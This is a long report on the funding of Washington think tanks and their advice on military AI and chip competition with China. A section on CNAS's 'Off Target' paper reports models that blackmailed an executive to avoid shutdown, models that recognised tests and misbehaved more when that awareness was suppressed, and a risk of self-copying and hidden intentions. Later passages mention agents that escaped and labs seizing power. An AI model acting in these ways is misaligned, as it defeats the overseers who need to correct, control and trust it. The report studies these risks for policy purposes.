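CNAS discloses enough to roughly estimate its donors' shares of its revenue. Its 2024 tax filing showed revenue of $14,063,810, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center. The percentages below are approximate because the filing and the donor list may not cover exactly the same 12 months. The sums use the lowest amount in each donor's band.

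| Group | Main donors | At least | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, cloud and data companies | Amazon, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Scale AI | $900,000 | 6% |
| Chip companies | Intel, Qualcomm, Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association | $350,000 | 2% |
| Defense companies | Northrop Grumman, Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, RTX, BAE Systems, Boeing | $1,000,000 | 7% |
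| Charities concerned with AI risk | Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge | $600,000 | 4% |
| Pentagon bodies | AI office, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, DARPA, European Command | $950,000 | 7% |
| Foreign governments | Japan, Taiwan, Germany | $400,000 | 3% |

Together these donors supplied at least 30 percent of a year's revenue, and no single group dominates. But the minimums can be far below the actual amounts. The first two groups gave at least $1.25 million. If Amazon gave exactly $500,000 and every other company gave the most its band allows, the total would be about $2.3 million, or 16 percent of revenue. Amazon may have given much more, because the top band has no upper limit.

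Coefficient Giving's share of CNAS's revenue is easier to estimate. Its 2022 grant averaged $1.7 million a year, about 12 percent of the total, but CNAS's donor list shows only that the foundation gave $500,000 or more. The top band on CSIS's donor list starts even lower, at $250,000, so a reader can't tell a gift of that size from one of $5 million.

### What the Quincy tracker counts

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, launched a free database of think-tank funding in 2025. Its researchers record funding from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. The contractors are the 100 largest defense companies plus nine others, such as Palantir and IBM. According to the Think Tank Funding Tracker, the researchers use only what think tanks disclose about themselves, and when a donation is disclosed as a range, they count the low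 end.

The Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026) covers 75 think tanks in its March version. It ranks the Atlantic Council first in contractor money since 2019, with $12.8 million, followed by CNAS with $8.1 million and CSIS with $6.2 million. The Atlantic Council also received the most from foreign governments, at $25.3 million. Brookings received $18.5 million from them and the Carnegie Endowment $13.8 million, while CNAS and CSIS each received less than $4 million. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that contractors gave CNAS $1.42 million in 2024.

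Anyone studying AI policy needs sources besides the tracker, which leaves out foundations, individuals and any technology company not on its list of contractors. Coefficient Giving's millions therefore do not appear. The tracker also can't cover the roughly 40 percent of the 75 think tanks that publish no donors.

The Quincy Institute also scores think tanks on transparency, from zero to five. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, which introduced the tracker, gave four each to CNAS, CSIS and Quincy itself. Brookings scored lower, partly because it received just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, but considers requests from other donors case by case.

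Quincy's researchers openly explain that its choice of categories follows from its politics. It takes no money from the three kinds of donor it tracks, and some of its strongest support comes from the philanthropies of George Soros and Charles Koch, according to the Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Quincy Institute's Nick Cleveland-Stout*. The brief that introduced the tracker warned that its data do not imply causation. The 2026 press release was less careful and suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. The figures are still useful because they come from the think tanks, but they cannot show whether donors changed anybody's mind.

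### An interview study on nuclear weapons

Donors could affect advice by paying for some subjects and not others, or for jobs that suit people with certain views. Researchers might avoid conclusions that would upset a donor. A donor could also ask for changes directly. Nobody seems to have studied all this systematically for AI, and the nearest evidence concerns nuclear weapons.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris examined the donors of 45 leading foreign-policy and defense think tanks in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They chose the think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking and excluded seven that published too little about their funding. All 45 had accepted money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Those governments include every member of NATO as well as Japan, South Korea and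 Australia, which makes the result less surprising.

In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. One analyst had seen a director cancel an entire project under pressure from its main funder. Such censorship was rare, but all but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A grant manager at a defense company hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and cared little about their research.

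Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors have the most influence when they choose whom to fund. Donors who fund researchers they agree with don't need to change what those researchers write. Egeland and Pelopidas added in a later summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, that they valued much of the work these think tanks do but were worried about the field as a whole.

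Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. Egeland and Pelopidas found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, which may have led them to people with similar complaints, and they did not compare reports by funded and unfunded researchers. They also left out donors who favor disarmament, whose money they considered tiny by comparison. In AI, by contrast, a foundation worried about the technology is among the largest donors at two of the main institutes. One interviewee thought that a mixture of donors protected researchers' freedom, while another thought it pushed them toward bland conclusions.

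### The evidence for AI programs

Funding has clearly affected which subjects CNAS studies. Its first stability project lasted only as long as its grant. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2018) dates the grant to September 2018. Without Coefficient Giving's money, CNAS would probably do less on misalignment and loss of control. But the influence went both ways, since Paul Scharre had been writing about autonomous weapons for years before Open Philanthropy first supported his work.

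Coefficient Giving's support probably also paid for staff. A CNAS staff list from around the start of 2026 gave Michael Depp and Liam Epstein titles that included the project's name. A donor can affect who gets such a job without interviewing candidates, because the subject attracts people who already think it is important.

Self-censorship is harder to document because it leaves no text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, heard for months that think-tank staff were afraid to publish work against Nvidia's interests. There were rumors of hostile press stories and attempts to get people fired, but Adler said there was no "smoking gun". The fear had some basis. Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion a year from AI chip sales to China, and when Congress considered new limits, the company ran a lobbying campaign that blamed the limits on "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out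 swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*.

None of this depends much on donations. Nvidia gives each of the three institutes in the first table less than $100,000 a year, which is under 1 percent of revenue at CNAS. A researcher who fears the company would have more reason to worry about its lobbyists than about losing its donation.

The best-known case of direct donor involvement predates the current programs. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private report on whether it should join an agreement restricting missile and drone exports. Leaked emails showed Michèle Flournoy, then the head of CNAS, sending the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asking whether it was what he had in mind. He later praised the report for helping "push the debate in the right direction". The Atlantic Council once let the same ambassador comment on a draft about Iran. Its author accepted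 some small changes but kept her main argument. Quincy's researchers, who describe both episodes, consider such explicit arrangements rare.

More recent pressure has come from the Pentagon. *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (Axios, 2025) reported that it decided to freeze out think tanks in July 2025, days after withdrawing from the Aspen Security Forum. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order to align senior officers' education with "the warrior ethos" and American values, according to the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The order canceled 93 fellowships at 22 institutions. *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (Department of War, 2026) lists four at CSIS and two each at Brookings, the Atlantic Council, CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations.

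The order concerned officers' fellowships, not AI or donations. But the Pentagon is also one of the biggest donors to CNAS and the Atlantic Council, and their researchers now know that it will cut ties with institutions it considers unfriendly.

### What the independence policies cover

CNAS says it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work. It takes foreign money only for research and related scholarly activities, and it publishes its donors every year. These rules bar donors from dictating conclusions but not from choosing subjects.

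They also leave readers to find possible conflicts themselves. Responsible Statecraft (2020), Quincy's magazine, criticized CNAS and CSIS for taking money from Taiwan's representative office without mentioning it in their work on Taiwan. CNAS replied that it followed its independence policy and publicized that policy on all reports, but the policy offered no guidance on disclosing conflicts in a report. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a later CNAS report, names the charity that paid for it in the acknowledgments and links to the full donor list. The disclosure does not mention that the list includes several companies the government would watch more closely under the report's recommendations.

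CSIS lists gifts of $5,000 or more, grouped by whether they came from companies, governments, foundations or individuals. According to CSIS's *Our Donors*, its funding includes money tied to particular projects and money it can spend as it chooses. The lists do not show which gifts are tied to projects, even though a gift for a project on chips has more potential to affect the result than one that helps cover general costs such as rent.

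Some institutions go further. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, discloses the exact amount of almost every donation it receives. RAND does not accept money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, but it relies heavily on Pentagon funding.

### Advice that went against donors

CNAS researchers have several times recommended policies that some of its donors would dislike. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan and colleagues, recommended legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a White House plan for compulsory testing and information sharing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, were donors that year. The challenge to them was fairly mild, though, because the government would use the plan only if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate.

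The advice on chips was less welcome to Nvidia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued for stricter enforcement. That August, after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China for a 15 percent fee, CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) featured a podcast episode called "Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost". The Atlantic Council, which also received donations from Nvidia, published an equally firm argument against the later H200 sales.

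These cases are good evidence that donors don't simply buy conclusions, but weaker evidence that money has no effect, because another donor often wanted the same advice. Open Philanthropy paid for the smuggling paper, and Founders Pledge paid for the report on testing. Amazon and other American cloud companies might even gain from a rule requiring Nvidia to offer them chips before selling to China.

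A harder test would be a CNAS report, paid for by Coefficient Giving, arguing that the foundation's worries about advanced AI are exaggerated. The closest item on the AI Security and Stability project's reading list is a commentary, "To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller", which gives more weight to the harm AI tools already do to people's health than to long-term dangers. It differs from the foundation in emphasis but doesn't reject its concerns.

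## What do they advise on AI in war?

Most experts at these think tanks want the US military to adopt AI quickly, test it thoroughly, and keep people responsible for the use of force. They disagree mainly about what to do when these aims conflict, for instance when testing takes too long or a person can't keep up with a machine. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre argued that the United States must both speed up adoption and keep AI under human control. He blamed the Pentagon's delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, not on ethics policies.

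### What directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the internal Pentagon order that Scharre's working group drafted in 2012. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them by itself is autonomous, but a missile fired at a target a person has picked is not.

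The directive does not ban such weapons. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve every shot. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator.

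Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment, not people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

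Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, found that the update to the policy had made some rules stricter and others looser. An autonomous weapon now needed limits on where it could operate, in addition to how long, and a substantial change to its algorithms or targets required new approval. However, tests no longer had to "ensure" that a weapon worked, only to provide sufficient confidence. Supervised defensive weapons no longer needed people stationed beside them, who could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. The phrase about human judgment stayed the same, which Scharre considered important because American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations.

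It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version for not clearing up the ambiguities of the old one.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the update cut testing short.

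The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require a way for operators to intervene, records of how each system selected its targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had just proposed cutting by two-thirds, would check that the weapons work.

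### Why a learning system is harder to test

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) pointed out that traditional testing works well when a machine reacts to only a few measurements. A fuse that reads three sensors with ten settings each has 1,000 combinations, and testers could try them all. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number more than 3,000 digits long. Testers of an image-recognition system can only try a sample and hope that other images are similar, and an enemy will look for the cases they missed.

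The IDA researchers raised two further problems. Soldiers avoid many mistakes through training and common sense, so nobody has had to write tests for those mistakes, but somebody must write them for machines. Machines that share a design and training are also likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. Unlike tired gunners, who make individual mistakes, a whole fleet of drones might misread the same decoy.

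Josh Wallin of CNAS studied what the Pentagon should do about this in CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025). He advised against starting from a broad definition of AI, which would sweep in old software that engineers already understand well. The Pentagon should instead list the characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain, and look for those. His other proposals included:

- contracts that make companies disclose which parts of a system use such techniques, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI"
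- measurable versions of the Pentagon's ethical principles, since a tester cannot check whether a system is "equitable" without knowing what to measure
- shared simulation tools, so that each program does not have to build its own
- early and regular contact between developers, testers and the troops who will use the system, partly because good technical scores may not mean success in a mission.

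Wallin also wanted the Pentagon to reconsider its safety rules for tests. Losing a crewless vehicle on a test range can be expensive, but it does not put a crew at risk, so some tests could be more efficient. His advice was partly meant to make testing quick enough that commanders would not be tempted to skip it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, spoke at the report's launch. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warned that rushing to field AI before China does could leave too little time for testing, so that troops would discover the faults in battle.

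### When the system has learned the wrong goal

In *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, Caleb Withers and two co-authors quoted the Pentagon's AI strategy, which accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They agreed that the Pentagon should move urgently, but thought it needed to treat misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability.

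More capability usually helps a system that is merely unreliable, but if a targeting system has learned to pursue the wrong targets, more capability may only help it find them. The paper describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to go right, and it still went right when researchers moved the coin. The original training could not have revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A military system might similarly learn to win battles without regard for escalation.

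Withers and his co-authors reviewed work by AI companies and other researchers rather than running their own experiments. This work included a test in which Anthropic gave models access to a simulated company's email. In one scenario, a model could discover an executive's affair and use it to avoid being shut down, and leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic, as the paper acknowledged.

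A second result, more troubling for anyone who relies on tests, is that a model can pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Both models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the general problem.

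The authors thought misalignment might be more likely in military use. War produces situations unlike those in training, and enemies try to make systems fail. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, while a military needs models that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force, but only when authorized. This is plausible, though the authors noted that there was only limited research on whether a military setting changes how models behave.

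Their most practical recommendation was to test the safeguards on the assumption that the model is working against its operators. A team of people gets the access the model would have, for example to email or code repositories, and looks for a way to do harm that the safeguards don't stop. They also wanted agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. They warned agencies not to penalize developers simply because a model's written reasoning shows bad intentions, since developers might respond by training the model to hide those intentions.

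They worried most about using AI for offensive cyber work, where a model might copy itself to outside computers, and for AI research, where it might pass its flaws on to its successors. Coefficient Giving paid for the paper.

### Language models in a foreign-policy crisis

A model can follow its instructions and still give aggressive advice. Benjamin Jensen's team at the CSIS Futures Lab and the company Scale AI tested for this with the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, published in 2025. They gave seven language models 400 expert-written scenarios on military escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation between states, and compared the actions the models recommended.

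Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A planner who used a model to predict China's next move could therefore get a prediction that understated the risk of escalation.

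A short written scenario leaves out most of what happens in a real crisis, such as an argument between advisers or new intelligence arriving an hour later. Developers have also replaced all seven models, so the ranking doesn't show how the models the Pentagon can buy now would compare. A model's tendencies can change with each new version, so a staff using one for planning should test every version on the decisions the staff faces.

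### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each government believing that its rivals could still strike back after an attack. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues, examines how AI might weaken that belief. It covers the United States, Russia and China, because China's nuclear build-up means the first two are no longer the only major nuclear powers.

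Their first concern was nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. If AI sorted the warning data, for example, a false alarm could reach a president who had only minutes to check it. Their second concern was the balance between the arsenals. AI that could find hidden submarines or mobile launchers would threaten a country's ability to strike back, and its leaders might feel pressure to fire before they lost their weapons. The third was entanglement, the mixing of AI-enabled conventional forces with nuclear ones. An attack on a satellite might be meant to blind conventional forces, but if the satellite also carries nuclear warnings, its owner may suspect that a nuclear attack is coming.

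In all three areas, Stokes and colleagues thought the danger depended on which tasks people still do, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. AI could therefore make some things safer. They recommended using it to strengthen defenses in space and cyberspace, for instance, because a country has less reason to attack satellites that are hard to disable. They also wanted ways to manage crises with China and Russia, though they expected little cooperation from either. Their report synthesizes existing research for non-specialists, so it is more useful for classifying the dangers than for judging how likely they are.

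Stokes and colleagues asked for criteria on exactly how and when to keep people involved in all nuclear-related processes, not just the decision to launch. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts for a study that began with a similar worry, that the person making the final decision may be relying on information that AI has made unreliable.

Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons human is the easier part to agree on. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) described a growing international consensus on it, which includes the American and Chinese presidents' statement of November 2024. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

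### What the drones in Ukraine and Russia show

The best battlefield evidence on autonomy comes from Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Wadhwani Center, draws on that evidence and on interviews with US Army units. By their account, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

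Most of these drones still need a crew. Flying one small drone into a target takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most drones also need a constant radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can break. Software that recognizes targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, and more of it would let a drone finish its mission after losing the link.

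Bondar and Mande were more interested in the software that coordinates drones. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone, and its Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, sensors and civilian reports into a shared picture of the battlefield. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew as units asked for new functions. The Pentagon, by contrast, tends to start with a grand concept and spend years getting it to the troops, while each service builds its own version.

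They recommended a single military-owned system that works with any company's drones, and said the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group should run the effort. The group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set deadlines for settling the plans for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

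Bondar and Mande also wanted Directive 3000.09 to cover software that can select targets and order a strike, even if it is not inside a weapon. This is a good idea, because a program that assigns targets to a thousand drones makes more important decisions than any one of them, and reviewing only the drones would miss it. The change would also bring more systems under review, which is in some tension with their wish to move faster.

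Their case for urgency is less consistent. Early in the brief, they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Later, they argue against "indefinite caution", saying that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from them. Their numbers are strong evidence that cheap drones matter, but much weaker evidence that an army gains an advantage by removing the human operators, because people control most of those drones.

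In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) of the Atlantic Council also expected American forces to fight with poor communications or none. He treated buying AI for such conditions and teaching troops to use it responsibly as separate problems. A large drone budget can solve the buying problem without doing much for the training.

### The war with Iran and the dispute with Anthropic

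In the war with Iran, AI's main role was finding and processing targets. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and Palantir's Maven Smart System sped up the work, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Maven had mostly used computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that identifies objects in images, but had recently added frontier models. Carnegie was more doubtful that the military could soon make similar progress with physical autonomous systems.

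Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. This rate doesn't show how many targets were mistakes, or how long anyone spent checking each one, since many teams work at once. Futurism cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that more than 3,000 of the strikes had used intelligence gathered by Anthropic's Claude. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on April 2, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft, which Bondar and Mande saw as a reason to send machines in place of people.

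The military was using Claude while its leaders were in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that made it. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that AI suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said Claude would "pollute" the defense supply chain.

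Scharre thought the bigger question behind the dispute was how people can keep control of a war that machines fight at their own speed. In his March commentary, he predicted that people would have to trust AI because they couldn't supervise everything it was doing. Yet models can make things up, enemies can manipulate them, and in tests some have schemed against their users. A second commentary, CNAS (2026), added in April that the dangers of military AI go beyond autonomous weapons. Withers and his co-authors thought the dispute came partly from different views of how to handle unreliable or misaligned models. If so, better evidence about the models might have narrowed it.

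Bondar and Mande came closer to the Pentagon's position. They wanted the government to own its drone-coordination software, partly so that a chief executive could not interfere with it. They have a point, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. But Anthropic's refusal also drew attention to uses of AI that Congress had not clearly regulated.

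Trump's June memorandum settled much of this in the government's favor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their AI, and it makes the military chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for that use. The memorandum therefore weakened an outside limit on military AI. It also reopened the main internal limit by ordering a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Both changes make the Senate bill more important, although its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

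### The case for banning autonomous weapons

Supporters of a ban argue that machines should not decide whom to kill. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with these laws. If a machine kills the wrong people, it may also be hard to hold anyone responsible, because nobody chose that particular strike.

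Many governments want a stricter rule than the American one. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," gives the military more discretion, and it may decide that a particular weapon needs very little human judgment.

A practical objection is that supervision often fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argued that people who supervise fast machines end up approving whatever the machines propose, because they have too little time and tend to trust automated advice.

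Defenders of the American approach reply that autonomy is not illegal or unethical in itself, as Scharre put it, and that militaries want rules so that their weapons work as intended. They also point out that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, both already in service, have autonomous modes because a person may be too slow to stop many missiles at once. A ban would need exceptions for these systems, and those would be hard to write. The NSCAI's older objections about verification and cheating still apply while Russia experiments with autonomous drones in Ukraine.

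But Scharre largely accepts the critics' point about supervision. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Operators were "in the loop" both times but did not properly understand what the automation was doing, so requiring a person to take part would not have prevented those deaths. The American policy therefore relies heavily on testing and on limits of time and place, and Wallin and Withers both found that the Pentagon's testing needs major improvement. Until it improves, the case for fielding weapons that choose human targets on their own is weak.

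A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, with an exception for defense against missiles and vehicles, might be easier to agree on than a complete ban. The directive already makes a similar distinction, since supervised defensive weapons can skip senior review only if they fire at equipment. But the rule would not have saved the crews of the two aircraft, because aircraft also count as equipment.

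## What do they advise on competition with China?

Most of these experts want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and many see controls on advanced chips as the best way to do it. They disagree about what the lead is for and whether treating the competition as a race makes AI more dangerous.

### The argument for keeping a lead

The argument starts from the claim that countries with better AI will have stronger militaries and economies. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) cites the US military's use of Claude in the war with Iran. So far, the economic effects are harder to see.

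Supporters treat compute as the scarce input. Research papers and engineers cross borders fairly easily, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Segal explained in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs believe in scaling laws, which hold that models improve at a predictable rate as their size, data and compute increase. If those leaders are right, the country with the most chips will usually have the best models.

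The United States and its allies control the best chips. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. Segal put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, measured by performance, and China's at 15 percent. Remler cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing power if it exported no advanced chips.

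Supporters conclude that denying China these chips buys time. Chinese developers have partly confirmed this. Alibaba and DeepSeek have acknowledged that chip shortages hurt them, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with American companies might be widening. But the case for denying the chips also assumes that the United States will do something useful with the time, which figures on chips can't establish.

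### How the chip controls work, and where they leak

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted what companies could sell to China without a license from the Commerce Department. Gregory Allen, then at CSIS, described four chokepoints that month: the most powerful AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. The government was trying to stop China from buying the chips or making its own. The rules also apply to foreign companies, since a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can require an American license.

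CNAS researchers writing in Just Security (2026) named three ways around the controls: smuggling, overseas data centers and distillation. Smugglers ship chips to China through third countries. Renting chips in a foreign data center is harder to stop, because a Chinese company can use them over the internet without importing anything. The Commerce Department's November rule extended the controls to some of this remote access, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies now need a license to use advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

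Distillation reduces the need for chips. A developer collects a stronger model's answers, often through many accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model on them. This takes much less compute than building an equally good model without that help. Remler considered distillation China's most important answer to the controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that the practice was serious but did not fully explain how Chinese labs had built world-class models. If Chan is right, stopping distillation would slow those labs less than Remler hoped.

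President Trump's approval of Nvidia's H200 sales has also given China a legal way to buy these chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders argued in a CNAS commentary that the sales threaten a key American advantage, because Chinese labs previously had to train their models on weaker hardware. Egan and Michelle Nie later recommended stricter limits on chipmaking equipment as well. Blocking equipment has a longer effect than blocking a shipment of chips, because it limits what China can make for years.

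Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows why they care about manufacturing. In March 2025 Allen reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Huawei's AI chips, which Huawei had ordered through front companies. That would be enough for about a million of its newer chips. Huawei could obtain advanced chips this way even though Chinese factories struggled to make them.

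Nvidia and other opponents of the controls argue that the controls give Huawei a captive market, because Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will help improve Huawei's software instead of continuing to use Nvidia's. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a podcast with Chan and R. David Edelman, similarly notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Egan and Nie's proposal partly addresses this concern, since a captive market helps Huawei less if it can't get enough chips made. But the proposal depends on cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments, because companies in those countries make much of the chipmaking equipment.

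### What a lead is for

In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel wanted a lead in AI to bring more than military or economic advantage. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and space travel, which changed people's idea of what humanity could do as well as the balance of power. He argued that whoever leads in AI will strongly influence what other countries consider acceptable in four domains, and he rated the chances of cooperation in each.

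| Domain | Examples | Influence of the US and China | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, moral judgment in war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in high-risk fields, loss of control of agents | Medium | Medium-low |

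Drexel admitted that these problems call for cooperation, but he did not expect China to provide much of it. He thought two nearly equal rivals would keep lowering their standards to avoid falling behind, so he wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. His recommendations included:

- more compute, data and talent, and stronger institutions
- a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence to plan how AI could improve American democracy
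- a fund, set up with partner countries, for technology that supports democracy, equal to 15 percent of China's estimated yearly spending on tools of authoritarian control
- an international declaration on responsible uses of AI in biotechnology.

His advice on catastrophic risk is less convincing. He rated it the most promising of the four domains for cooperation, yet he wanted American leaders to talk about it less, because developing countries may see safety rules as a way to hold them back and China exploits this suspicion. He also considered China's poor safety culture the biggest danger, and thought that spreading American AI might therefore do more good than limited agreements with Beijing. That assumes American developers are careful enough, which the escapes of their agents in 2026 put in doubt.

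Segal was less sure that an American lead would belong to the American government. He described the AI world as bipolar, with the United States producing 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. Countries such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to specialize in chips, energy or data centers and depend less on both powers. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, they may never catch up.

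Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold most of the knowledge of how to build frontier models. Segal warned that such companies could cut a weaker country off from models or data in a dispute over taxes, and that one that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power. He advised Washington to support innovation and build a predictable relationship with the labs. He thought that politicizing the relationship, as in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, would slow progress and make foreign governments distrust American technology.

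This usefully corrects accounts in which "America" has a lead. But close ties with the labs could leave the government dependent on them for information about their own products. Segal acknowledged that the companies understand their technology better than regulators do, which is a good reason for the government to have its own testers.

### What Chinese models can already do

Remler rejected the race framing because officials who ask only how far behind China is will relax when the American lead grows and despair when it shrinks. His objection had little to do with wanting less competition. He argued that officials should ask what Chinese models can do, since a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model can run a better one.

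He illustrated this with two charts of scores on CyBench, a set of hacking problems. One shows American models increasing their lead over Chinese ones, and the other shows Chinese models becoming steadily more dangerous. Both are accurate, but an official who saw only the first might think the problem was going away.

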